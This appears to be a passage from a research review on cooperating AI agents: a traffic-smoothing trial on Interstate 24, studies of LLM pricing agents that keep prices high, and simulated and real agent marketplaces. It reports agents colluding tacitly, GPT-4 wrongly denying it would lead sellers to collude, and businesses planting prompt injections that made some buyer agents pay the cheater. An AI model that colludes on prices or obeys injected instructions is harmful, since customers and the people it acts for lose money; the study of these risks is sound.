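The trial ran from 14 to 18 November 2022, on a road with 276 cameras covering a 4.2-mile stretch. On Monday, more than 80 cars drove with ordinary cruise control. Bad weather kept the main fleet off the road on Tuesday. The fleet used the trained controller from Wednesday, and all 100 cars took part on Friday. The cameras recorded about 600,000 vehicle trajectories each morning.

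Several of the problems were technical faults unrelated to traffic. The controller was supposed to work only when a car was heading west, and an early version checked this by testing whether the car's latitude was rising. When a car was stationary, small GPS errors could make its latitude appear to fall, so the software registered that it had turned round. The server went offline for about ten minutes on Wednesday, and on Thursday it responded slowly or not at all. Friday was the only day with the full fleet and no recorded faults.

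### Savings in simulation and on the road

Jang and colleagues had simulated the final controller in three kinds of traffic, with one controlled car in every 25. The ranges below come from two versions of the server's speed planner, and the last column follows from the miles per gallon:

| Simulated traffic | Miles per gallon without controller | With controller | Fuel saved per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
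| **Stop-and-go waves** | 37.9 | 46.0–49.2 | 17–23% |
| **Slow queue at a bottleneck** | 33.6 | 34.6 | 3% |
| **Free-flowing** | 36.9 | 36.8 | 0% |

The fuel saving on the road is much harder to establish, because nobody knows how the same traffic would have moved without the controlled cars. Comparing Friday with Tuesday doesn't help much, because the weather was different, and mornings vary a great deal even without bad weather. Ji and colleagues later estimated that smoother driving on this road could save a daily average of about 2.5% to 17.5% of fuel, depending on the day.

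Jang and colleagues therefore grouped vehicles by their distance from the nearest active controlled car ahead. Vehicles close behind a controlled car burned less fuel on average and varied less in speed than those further back. On Friday, a measure of the spread of speeds and accelerations in slow traffic was 29% lower within 300 metres of a controlled car than at 300–600 metres.

In their review of earlier work, Ji and colleagues list a 12–16% saving for these controllers in the field and 35% in simulation. On those figures, the field saving was less than half the simulated one. But Jang and colleagues' simulations of the final controller gave savings of 0–23%, so the size of the shortfall depends on which simulated traffic is the right comparison. There were also fewer controlled cars on the road than in the simulator. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit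 local controllers*, put the expected share at 1–3% of traffic.

The distance comparison may exaggerate the benefit for two reasons. First, fuel use was measured as a rate over time, and vehicles close behind a controlled car drove more slowly, so they could have burned less fuel per minute without burning less per mile. Second, the comparison includes only controllers that were switched on. According to Hayat and colleagues, cruise control can switch itself off when another car cuts in closely or the car ahead brakes hard, so active controllers may have been more common where traffic was already calm. The results are reasonable evidence that the cars smoothed traffic, but weak evidence of how much fuel they saved.

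Hayat and colleagues made a cleaner comparison during the same week, using one car with a hand-written controller instead of a trained one. They followed a single wave and compared the vehicles behind the car with those up to 1,400 metres ahead, which it couldn't have affected. The table shows the difference in speed variance, a measure of how unevenly vehicles drive:

| Vehicles included behind the car | Speed variance compared with vehicles ahead |
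|---|---|
| **Up to 200 m** | −58% |
| **Up to 600 m** | −52% |
| **Up to 1,000 m** | −22% |
| **Up to 1,400 m** | +5% |

The wave continued in a lane without a controlled car, which supports the conclusion that the car absorbed it. But the waves began to return about 600 metres behind the car, so one car can't calm a whole motorway. The evidence comes from only one wave on one morning, and Hayat and colleagues measured speeds but not fuel use. A stronger test would switch the whole fleet's controllers on and off at random times during each morning, much as Stern and colleagues did with one car on the ring.

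### How much fuel there is to save

Ji and colleagues calculated how much fuel smoother driving could save. They used camera data from nine weeks of weekday mornings on the same road in 2024 to reconstruct more than 500,000 drives. For each drive, they computed a smoother version with the same start, finish and travel time. The car in the smoother version could never get ahead of the original or fall more than 0.1 miles (160 metres) behind it.

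For passenger cars, fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions fell by 9.8–14.1% on average, depending on the lane. The calculation uses the whole drive, including later events, so a real controller would struggle to do as well. Yet the road trial's figure is slightly higher, at 12–16%. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because they come from different fuel models and different days, and the trial had no such limit on gaps. But the comparison is another reason to treat the trial's figure as optimistic.

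A small gap is enough for much of the saving, with an allowance of 0.02 miles (32 metres) saving 6–11%. Lorries could save 26–32% with the larger gap, more than twice as much as cars. Savings were small in the slowest traffic, because a car would need an impractically large gap to avoid such deep slowdowns.

### Why the controller worked outside the simulator

The trained controller had several advantages that a language model negotiating a contract lacks. The physics of one car following another is simple, and researchers can measure it precisely. The recordings supplied real traffic waves. The controller could change only two settings, so it had few ways to do something unexpected, and the factory cruise control could override a bad choice. The team had also tested four cars on Interstate 24 beforehand and got similar results when it replayed their drives in the simulator. That check covered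 the controlled cars, but not how the surrounding drivers would respond to them over time.

In Hayat and colleagues' road test, the radar lost the car ahead several times, which can happen on bends and slopes. The controller could then settle at too low a speed and stay there, because the gap was too large for the radar to detect the car ahead. To prevent this, the researchers made the software assume a steadily growing gap whenever the signal disappeared, so the car would speed up until the radar detected the car ahead again.

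How other drivers respond is harder to fix with software. Jang and colleagues added lane changes based on recorded data to the simulator to test whether the controllers could cope with them. But people rarely leave a large gap in rush-hour traffic, so recordings of ordinary driving probably contain few examples of how others react to one. Ji and colleagues report that in earlier field experiments, some drivers cut into the gaps and others tailgated the slower car. Each car that cuts in takes up some of the space meant to absorb the next wave, and the controlled car has to slow down again to restore it. Three mornings with the trained fleet were too few to show whether regular commuters would learn to look for these gaps.

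## Unwanted cooperation: pricing agents that keep prices high

When sellers cooperate to keep prices high, their customers pay more, whereas the cooperation of the controllers on Interstate 24 helped the drivers behind them. Each seller gives up the quick gain from cutting its price because the others could retaliate later, as in CoopEval's repeated games. Sellers can do this without talking to each other, which economists call tacit collusion. Experimenters have produced it both with simple learning programs and with LLM agents whose main instruction was to maximise profit.

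### The competitive price, the monopoly price and the profit index

Most of these experiments use a simulated market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). In the basic version, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to supply, and they set their prices p₁ and p₂ at the same time. Seller 1's share of the potential customers is

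e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) ÷ [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1].

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither seller. A cheaper seller attracts more customers but not all of them, because some prefer the other product.

The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round. The monopoly price is what one owner of both shops would charge to maximise their combined profit. It is higher, because many of the customers that one shop loses go to the other. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, works out the two prices as 1.473 and 1.925. With 100 potential customers, the formula gives these profits per round:

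| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| **Both charge the competitive price** | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| **Both charge the monopoly price** | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| **Seller 1 cuts to 1.66, seller 2 stays at 1.925** | 41.2 | 20.1 |

As in the prisoner's dilemma, both sellers do better at the high price, but each could gain by undercutting the other.

The profit index measures how much of the possible gain the sellers achieve:

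(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If the sellers average 28 points each, the index is (28 − 22.3) ÷ (33.7 − 22.3), or 50%. It is 0% under competition and 100% under monopoly.

A low index doesn't always mean low prices, so it's worth checking the price as well as the profit. If both sellers charged 2.31, so many customers would stay away that each seller would earn only 23.9. The index would be 14%, even though customers would pay more than a monopolist would charge.

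### How Q-learning sellers learned to punish price cuts

Calvano and colleagues' sellers used Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning. Each seller keeps a table with an entry for every combination of last round's prices and its own next price. The entry is an estimate of the long-run profit from choosing that price in that situation. After each round, the seller updates the entry it used. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, give the rule as

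new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × [profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round].

Here α sets how quickly the estimates change and δ is the weight on future profit. Keppo and colleagues use α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95.

Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price and one tries a cut to 1.66. Its profit rises by 7.5 points, which raises the table entry for the cut. But if the rival has learned to answer with a low price, the best estimate for the next round is low, which lowers the entry again. A single round at the competitive price reduces the seller's profit by 11.4 points, or 10.8 after weighting by 0.95. Even if prices then recover, the cut has lost money overall, so the high price eventually has the higher entry in the table.

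Calvano and colleagues found strategies of this type in sellers that nobody had programmed to use them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes the sellers as answering a price cut with punishment that faded over several rounds.

Researchers disagree about how far the result generalises. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) lists studies in which programs appeared to collude because they explored too little and never properly tried the lower prices. The choice of algorithm also matters. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven standard learning algorithms in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most pairs ended near the competitive price, but one algorithm kept prices close to the maximum when it played against itself.

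Q-learning sellers are also hard to use in practice because they need long and costly training, during which competitors can easily exploit them. A language model can start setting prices straight away.

### How the wording of a prompt changed prices

Fish and colleagues put two copies of GPT-4 into Calvano and colleagues' market for 300 rounds at a time. Each agent received up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself in the previous round. It wasn't given the demand formula or told that its rival was software, and it couldn't send messages.

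The researchers compared two prompts, running each 21 times. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the agent should not take actions that "undermine profitability". The second instead encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually sells more units.

Both prompts produced prices above the competitive level. With the first, profits came close to the monopoly level. With the second, prices were clearly lower, averaging 1.69, and the average profit was 28.6, which gives a profit index of about 55%. Agents with the first prompt also correctly answered, when asked, that a lower price sells more, so the second prompt seems to have lowered prices by drawing attention to undercutting rather than by adding information.

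To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues read the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set its price again. This raised its price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore influence the price, but each effect is only about 5% of the difference between the monopoly price and cost, so avoiding price wars probably explains only part of why prices stayed high.

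The retaliation was also mild. With the first prompt, when a rival cut its price by 10 cents, the agent cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round. With the second prompt, it cut by even less. This is much milder than grim trigger, which retaliates permanently.

The behaviour persists in newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

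An honest seller might not notice that a pricing agent is keeping prices high. When the researchers asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether using it would lead a seller to collude, the reply was no.

### What happens when the sellers differ

Identical agents are a special case, because competing firms may buy software from different suppliers and give it different goals. Keppo and colleagues started from a condition for stable collusion. Under grim trigger, a seller in the market above gains 7.5 points by cutting its price once and then loses 11.4 points in every later round. Staying at the monopoly price is worthwhile if

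δ ≥ 7.5 ÷ (7.5 + 11.4), or about 0.40.

If the rival notices a cut only a quarter of the time, the expected loss is a quarter as large, and the threshold rises to 7.5 ÷ (7.5 + 2.85), or about 0.72. Collusion should therefore be harder when one seller is impatient or can't see the other's prices.

The experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs per condition, and a smaller set of runs with GPT-5-mini. "Patient" agents had instructions to weight the next round's profit at 0.95, and "impatient" ones to ignore the future. The table shows average prices relative to the competitive price:

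| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Both patient** | +22% | +57% |
| **Both impatient** | 0% | −29% |
| **One patient, one impatient** | +10% | +36% |
| **Only one sees the other's past prices** | +7% | +42% |
| **Larger and smaller model** | +21% | – |
| **Language model and trained Q-learning seller** | +2% | – |

In the last row, the Q-learning seller had stopped learning. When it kept learning, the figure was +8%. The two prices did not settle within 1,000 rounds in either case. Model size made almost no difference to the final price, though the mixed pair took more than twice as long to settle.

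Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between agents make collusion fragile. Customers paid less in most of the mixed pairs, but it isn't clear that the differences themselves were the cause. For DeepSeek-R1, the +10% result for a patient agent paired with an impatient one is about halfway between the results for two patient agents and two impatient ones, so replacing a patient agent with an impatient one would be enough to explain it. The test of access to prices can't be checked this way because the experiment had no pair in which both agents lacked the data.

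With GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged an average price of 2.31, which was so far above the monopoly price that their profit index was only about 14%. The pair with different patience averaged 2.00, which gives an index of about 97% if both agents charged roughly that price. The difference in patience lowered the price but made the pair more successful as a cartel.

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient DeepSeek-R1 sellers:

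| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1.80 | 1.47 | +22% |
| **3** | 2.00 | 1.37 | +46% |
| **4** | 1.63 | 1.33 | +23% |
| **5** | 1.51 | 1.31 | +15% |

The paper reports smaller differences for three, four and five sellers (+36%, +11% and +3%) because it compares every market with the competitive price for two sellers. More sellers would lower prices even without collusion, so a fairer benchmark is the competitive price for the same number of sellers. By that measure, four sellers kept prices as far above the competitive level as two did. Prices with five sellers never settled, and the +3% is based on the lowest price in the final round.

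### Mixing models from four companies

Lee made the comparison that was missing, by setting each mixed market against the uniform markets of the models in it. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds, with 20 runs for each mix. They ran on the cheapest models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Some of the results were:

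| Sellers | Profit index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| **Four Claude** | 79% | 1.91 |
| **Four Gemini** | 72% | 2.29 |
| **Four DeepSeek** | 24% | 1.51 |
| **Four GPT** | −15% | 2.62 |
| **Two Gemini, two Claude** | 92% | 2.08 |
| **Two Gemini, two DeepSeek** | 73% | 1.82 |
| **Two Claude, two DeepSeek** | 33% | 1.56 |
| **One of each** | 2% | 1.41 |

The index averaged 31% across all the mixed markets and 40% across the uniform ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. Only the market with one of each model was clearly less collusive than the uniform average. Two-model markets with Gemini tended to have a higher index than uniform markets of the same models, while those with Claude but not Gemini had a lower one. None of these effects is firm after correction for the number of tests.

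Lee attributes the pattern to each model's opening price and to when it stops changing its price. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Both cut their prices quickly at first, then almost stopped reacting after about 30 rounds, so prices stayed at whatever level they had reached. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices stayed at the opening 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The all-GPT markets never settled, and in most runs their prices drifted far above the monopoly level. High prices alone are therefore weak evidence of skilful coordination, although they harm customers either way.

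The sellers that kept prices high also earned less than those that followed at slightly lower prices. In the market shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That small gap moved enough customers to give DeepSeek sellers an index of 87% and Gemini sellers 59%. Fish and colleagues also found that when they paired their two prompts, the agent with the lower-price prompt earned more. If firms kept switching to the agent that earned most, as in CoopEval's simulation of spreading models, followers would become more common and fewer agents would be left to keep prices high.

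The same model can behave differently depending on how a firm connects it to the market. Bichler and colleagues found that agents playing against copies of themselves kept prices high when they chose a price every round from a full record that included the rival's prices. In another set-up, agents worked from summaries of their own profits. Every 25 rounds, they updated the probabilities of charging various prices, and software drew the actual prices from those probabilities. Prices then moved towards the competitive level. An inspector who checked only the prompt and the model's name could miss this difference between the set-ups.

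### A warning, expected damages and a new competitor

Garra tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1. A first step was to repeat Fish and colleagues' experiment, and the effect of the prompt reappeared at a lower level. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% for the second. Each remedy then had seven runs per prompt:

| Remedy | Average price, first prompt | Average price, second prompt | Competitive price |
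|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| **Warning** | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| **Expected damages** | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| **New competitor** | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.39 |

The agent's prompt included a two-sentence warning that an antitrust regulator monitored the market and that sustained high prices might lead to intervention or penalties. With the first prompt, the warning cut the excess over the competitive price by more than half.

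Expected damages work through the profits that the agents see. In each round, the software subtracts

probability of detection × accumulated overcharge.

The probability of detection rises when average prices stay well above the competitive level. The overcharge is the excess price times the number of units sold, and it builds up over time while older amounts fade. If both sellers hold the monopoly price under Garra's settings, the probability reaches 66% and the accumulated overcharge 24.7 points, so each seller loses 16.3 points a round. Each then earns 17.4 instead of 33.7, less than the 22.3 it would earn under competition. Garra didn't tell the agents about the rule, but most of the excess disappeared. A real authority would find this harder, because it would need to know both the competitive and the monopoly price to use the formula.

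The new competitor was a simple program that charged a random price around 1.47 and never reacted to the other sellers. It lowered the competitive price for the two agents to 1.39, and they charged less than that. Part of the price drop came from ordinary competition, as Garra points out, so the drop doesn't show how much the newcomer disrupted coordination. The ranking of the remedies is also tentative, because each prompt was run only seven times.

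### Whether telling agents not to collude works

Keppo and colleagues got a much stronger result with an instruction alone. They told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without saying how, and the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. Garra's warning left prices above the competitive level in six of the seven runs with the first prompt.

The market probably doesn't explain the different results, since both studies used two sellers and the same demand formula. The wording of the prompts differed more. One prompt contained instructions on what not to do, while the other described a risk and left profit as the top priority. The threatened penalties were also never imposed, so an agent that studies its own profits could learn to ignore them.

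The choice of model may also matter. GPT-5-mini set extreme prices in other conditions too, and its impatient agents charged 1.05 without any instruction about collusion. It may simply price near cost when it isn't keeping prices high. DeepSeek-V3.1 started from a more moderate price, so its price also had less room to fall.

A third study, *Institutional AI* (2026), tested a ban written into the prompt in a market where sellers choose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee's summary, the ban didn't reduce collusion, but enforcement from outside did. GPT-5 Mini was one of the three models, so the choice of model can't fully explain the differences between the studies' results. The ban may have failed because of the market. Each of the two sellers could supply one of two products more cheaply, and in an earlier study of this market LLM agents colluded by leaving each product to the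 cheaper seller. An agent might treat that as sensible specialisation and not apply the ban to it. A direct test would give the same models each of the three wordings in both markets.

Even if an instruction works, a firm may not keep it. At a price of 1.04, each seller earns about 2 points per round, compared with 22 under normal competition, so a firm would soon want to delete the instruction.

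### Prompts tuned for profit

Firms increasingly let software rewrite their prompts, keeping the changes that improve results. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested what this does to prices. Two GPT-5.2 agents traded for 30 rounds in each of four simulated markets. A language model then read the records and rewrote a page of advice that both agents shared. It did this three times, and was told to give only general strategies, not specific prices.

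The sellers' total profit didn't change significantly, but prices became steadier and each agent's profit moved closer to what it would earn under monopoly pricing. This shift was statistically significant by the third rewrite (p = 0.03), and the behaviour carried over to four new markets. The advice had come to include keeping a stable discount relative to the rival, avoiding identical prices, and raising prices when the rival did.

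The title suggests a larger effect than this. The agents already charged more than the competitive price before any tuning, so there was less left to gain. More importantly, the rewriting model had both sellers' records and was used to raise their combined profit, which is also a cartel's goal. A firm tuning its own agent would consider only its own profit, and in Lee's markets it could often have earned more by charging slightly less than its rival. Tian's set-up is closer to a software supplier that improves one pricing product and sells it to both competitors.

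### What the German petrol stations can confirm

The best-known field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), the published version of the petrol station study that Hammond and colleagues cite. Because there was no public list of stations that used pricing software, the researchers inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices and how quickly it reacted to rivals.

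In local markets with two stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software, by 28% in the 2020 working paper, but not when only one had. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too.

The finding supports the simulations' central claim that pricing programs can keep prices high when they face each other, but it can't show how they do so. Prices and margins don't reveal whether the programs punished price cuts or whether the two stations used the same supplier. The study also estimated which stations had adopted the software, so it probably put some in the wrong group. The stations adopted this software before LLM agents were available to set prices.

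The field study doesn't show whether variety among AI suppliers would protect drivers. Keppo and colleagues suggest that their own results help explain why both stations had to adopt, because different algorithms can't read each other's signals. But in a market with one adopter, the software competes with a station that still sets prices in the old way, not with a different algorithm.

The sizes of the two effects aren't directly comparable either. The field study measured margins, or price minus cost, while Keppo and colleagues report prices. The 22% price increase in their simulation raises the margin from 0.47 to 0.80, or by about 70%. Measured by margin, the simulated effect is therefore much larger than the one at the petrol stations.

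### What the law can reach

Competition law generally requires an agreement, and agents that merely watch each other's prices haven't made one in the usual sense. Enforcers have had more success acting against information sharing. The US Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted the use of competitors' non-public data. Keppo and colleagues see their test of agents' access to prices as support for this approach. However, their test hid ordinary posted prices from the agents, and a regulator could hardly do the same because customers need to see those prices.

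Officials have also indicated that firms will be held responsible for what their software does. Fish and colleagues quote a Justice Department official who said in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Which firm should be held responsible is less clear. In Lee's mixed markets, a rule against leading prices up would have caught the seller using Gemini, which gained less than the sellers that followed with slightly lower prices.

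## Markets in which agents buy and sell for people

The pricing experiments used a formula to represent customers, so the customers couldn't look for a better shop, ask a question or fall for a false claim. Two other projects put AI agents on both sides of the sale. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that Microsoft researchers simulated with invented customers and businesses. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when agents running on the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees, who then handed over the real goods.

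### One purchase, step by step

In Magentic Marketplace, an LLM agent represents each customer and each business. A customer's agent can search for businesses, send messages, check for replies and pay for an offer. A business's agent can answer messages and send order proposals, which list items and prices, but it can't contact a customer first.

One sample customer, Alice Babel, wants a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches for flautas and gets a list of restaurant names and descriptions. It asks some of these restaurants about the seating and music. Their agents reply and send proposals, and her agent pays for one of them.

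The score for a purchase is the customer's utility:

value × fit − price.

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $10.99 on average, Alice's value is $21.98. Her agent might then get one of these results:

| What the agent buys | Price | Fit | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flautas, with seating and music** | $9.50 | 1 | $12.48 |
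| **The same at a dearer restaurant** | $12.50 | 1 | $9.48 |
| **Flautas, without outdoor seating** | $8.00 | 0 | −$8.00 |
| **Nothing** | – | – | $0 |

Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all purchases. Alice loses far more from a restaurant without outdoor seating than from paying $3 too much. Welfare therefore mostly measures whether agents find a suitable business rather than how well they haggle. It leaves out what the businesses earn.

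### Better search and longer lists

To judge the agents, Bansal and colleagues calculated how well three simple rules would do. The first is to pick at random among the businesses that sell the right items. The second is to pick the cheapest of those businesses without checking the amenities. The third is to pick at random among the businesses with the right amenities, without checking prices.

With a keyword search that returned ten businesses a page, the commercial models beat the first two rules. When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare and also beat the third rule. Most of their losses with the keyword search therefore came from failing to find the right business rather than from how they dealt with it.

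The researchers also varied how many results the keyword search returned. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a web article about the study, gives approximate welfare figures for a market of 100 customers and 300 restaurants, where the maximum was about 2,200:

| | 3 results | 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | 2,000 | 1,100–1,400 |
| **GPT-4.1** | 1,850 | 1,700 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 1,800 | 600 |
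| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 1,700 | 1,350 |
| **GPT-4o** | 1,550 | 1,450 |

(The article puts GPT-5 at 1,400 with 100 results, but the 44% fall in the paper implies about 1,100. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.)

Every model did worse with more choice. Gemini sent over 100 messages per customer, but welfare still fell. Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote to businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Bansal and colleagues call this a paradox of choice, though they suspect their market design contributed to it.

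The market's design probably contributed a lot to the fall in welfare. The researchers built three businesses around each customer's order and made sure that an order tailored to one customer wouldn't satisfy another. A list of three could therefore contain nearly everything useful, and the other 97 results in a list of 100 were mostly distractions. The fall in welfare shows how badly some models handle irrelevant options. In a real city, the fortieth restaurant on the list might be the best one, so a longer list could also help.

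### The first offer usually wins

When several businesses sent proposals, the customer's agent nearly always paid for the one that arrived first. Bansal and colleagues call this first-proposal bias. Microsoft gives these shares:

| | First offer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **Qwen3-4B** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
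| **GPT-OSS-20b** | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

Bansal and colleagues summarise the results as a 10–30-fold advantage for the business that answers first, but the size of the advantage varies. When GPT-4.1 hired contractors, it took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a ratio of 4.5. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each may come from as few as 15 purchases.

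If the bias is real, businesses have a reason to spend money on faster replies instead of better food. But the agents may not have made bad choices. The companion test of search result order used three identical businesses, and the proposal test seems to have used the same ones. If all three offers are equally good, a customer loses nothing by taking the first. To show that agents sacrifice quality for speed, the researchers would have to make the later offers better and count how often the agents miss them.

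The order of the search results mattered much less. The leading models picked each of the three identical businesses about equally often, wherever it appeared in the list. This suggests the agents can compare options they see together but don't wait for others to arrive.

### Whether newer agents still stop early

In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) found a similar pattern when 28 models chose between New York hotels. Each prompt showed two hotels, and each pair was tested in both orders. Five models, all small, picked the first-listed hotel at least 88% of the time. The other 23 didn't simply follow the order, and 21 of those clearly preferred lower prices, other things being equal. This is good evidence that most models can compare offers side by side, though the study didn't test waiting.

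Searching for the best product is harder for agents. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that shares two authors with the Magentic paper, tested agents on simulated shopping websites where each task had exactly one best product. Agents bought it 78.6% of the time on neutral sites, but only 17.3% of the time on sites that used common sales techniques such as sponsored listings, fees disclosed late and countdown-style urgency. The products and their true prices were the same in both conditions.

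In one experiment, the researchers isolated the effect of prominence by moving a single inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs before the move and in all 60 after it, while purchases rose from 0 to 48. The additional views can't explain most of that increase.

Stronger models resisted the sales techniques better. On the general shopping site, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best product 51.7% of the time with little reasoning and 90% with more. But when the catalogue grew to 2,112 products, the same model with more reasoning stopped on the first of 88 pages in all 50 runs and bought something that met the basic requirements but wasn't the best. Without the sales techniques, it found the best product 90% of the time.

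Unlike the first-proposal test, the CAVEAT sites had no business agents, but the weakness looks similar because in both cases the agent settles for an acceptable option before it has seen the alternatives. Human shoppers also favour whatever comes first. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) compared 7,000 sessions by five models with field data on people. They found that the agents searched more widely than people did, and that a listing's rank had less effect on whether the agents inspected it.

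Designers can improve the agent or the procedure it follows. Li and colleagues added a procedure that makes the agent establish its user's goal before it browses and check its decision before it buys. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate with the large catalogue rose from 0% to 80%. Qwen3.5-27B, a much weaker model, had a success rate of only 4.2% on the standard tasks with the same procedure, so the procedure helps only agents that can follow it.

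Training can also teach an agent to wait before choosing a buyer. In one example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), three buyers opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. An untrained seller agent pursued the buyer who had bid $10.50 and got 1.5% of the possible gain. After reinforcement learning, the agent first tried its list price of $34.99 on all three, saw who raised their bid the most, and sold for $32.50, which gave it 84.7% of the possible gain.

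Changing the procedure may be simpler. Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, propose that a buyer launch several negotiating agents at once, all with the same price cap, while a separate manager accepts at most one deal. If the manager waited for several offers and compared them, the fastest seller would lose most of its advantage.

### False claims and planted instructions

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some invented awards or customer reviews, and some spread fear about competitors. Others used prompt injection, which means hiding text in the description that the customer's agent might mistake for an instruction from its operator.

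Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to any of the tactics. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, but the most forceful injections sometimes worked. Injections could make GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B send every payment to the cheating business, and the last two also paid more to businesses with fake credentials or reviews. Customers making the same request in the same market could therefore face very different risks, depending on which model their agent uses.

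### Four markets, one of them real

In Project Deal, each of the 69 employees could both buy and sell, with a budget of $100, and there were no businesses. Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. Software then gave the agents turns in random order in Slack, the company's chat system. The agents posted items, made offers and closed deals in ordinary language, and their owners couldn't intervene.

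Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and goods. Claude Opus 4.5 was then its most capable model, and Claude Haiku 4.5 its smallest:

| Market | Model for each person | Goods exchanged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Opus | Yes |
| **B** | Opus or Haiku, at random | No |
| **C** | Opus or Haiku, at random | No |
| **D** | Opus | No |

In market A, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The participants learned which market was real only after filling in a survey about all four.

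The comparison between models therefore comes from markets whose deals nobody carried out. This hardly affects the prices, because the agents worked from the same interviews in every market, but it means people judged the weaker model's purchases without receiving them.

### What the stronger model gained

Random assignment makes Project Deal much better evidence about unequal agents than a comparison between people who chose their own model. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the model made no difference:

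| | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **Deals per person** | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| **Price when selling** | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| **Price when buying** | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| **Chance of selling an item** | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
| **Satisfaction with deals (1–7)** | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price estimates compare sales of the same item across markets, and they are substantial relative to the median price of $12. Anthropic points out that they could be somewhat too high, because the agents chose which deals to make and Opus agents may have found better opportunities.

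Comparing raw average prices exaggerates the gap. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both agents were Opus. That $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 in the table, and much of it probably reflects which items those pairs happened to trade.

Opening prices may explain part of Opus's advantage. An Opus agent asked $60 for a laboratory-grown ruby, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer bargained it down to $35. Other work also suggests that opening offers strongly influence agents. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues found that negotiating agents understood what the other side wanted but made little use of it, so final deals depended heavily on the opening offers. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first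 offer influenced even agents on the opposite side of the market, who had no need to match it. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, final terms followed the opening offer more closely when the buyer opened than when the seller did.

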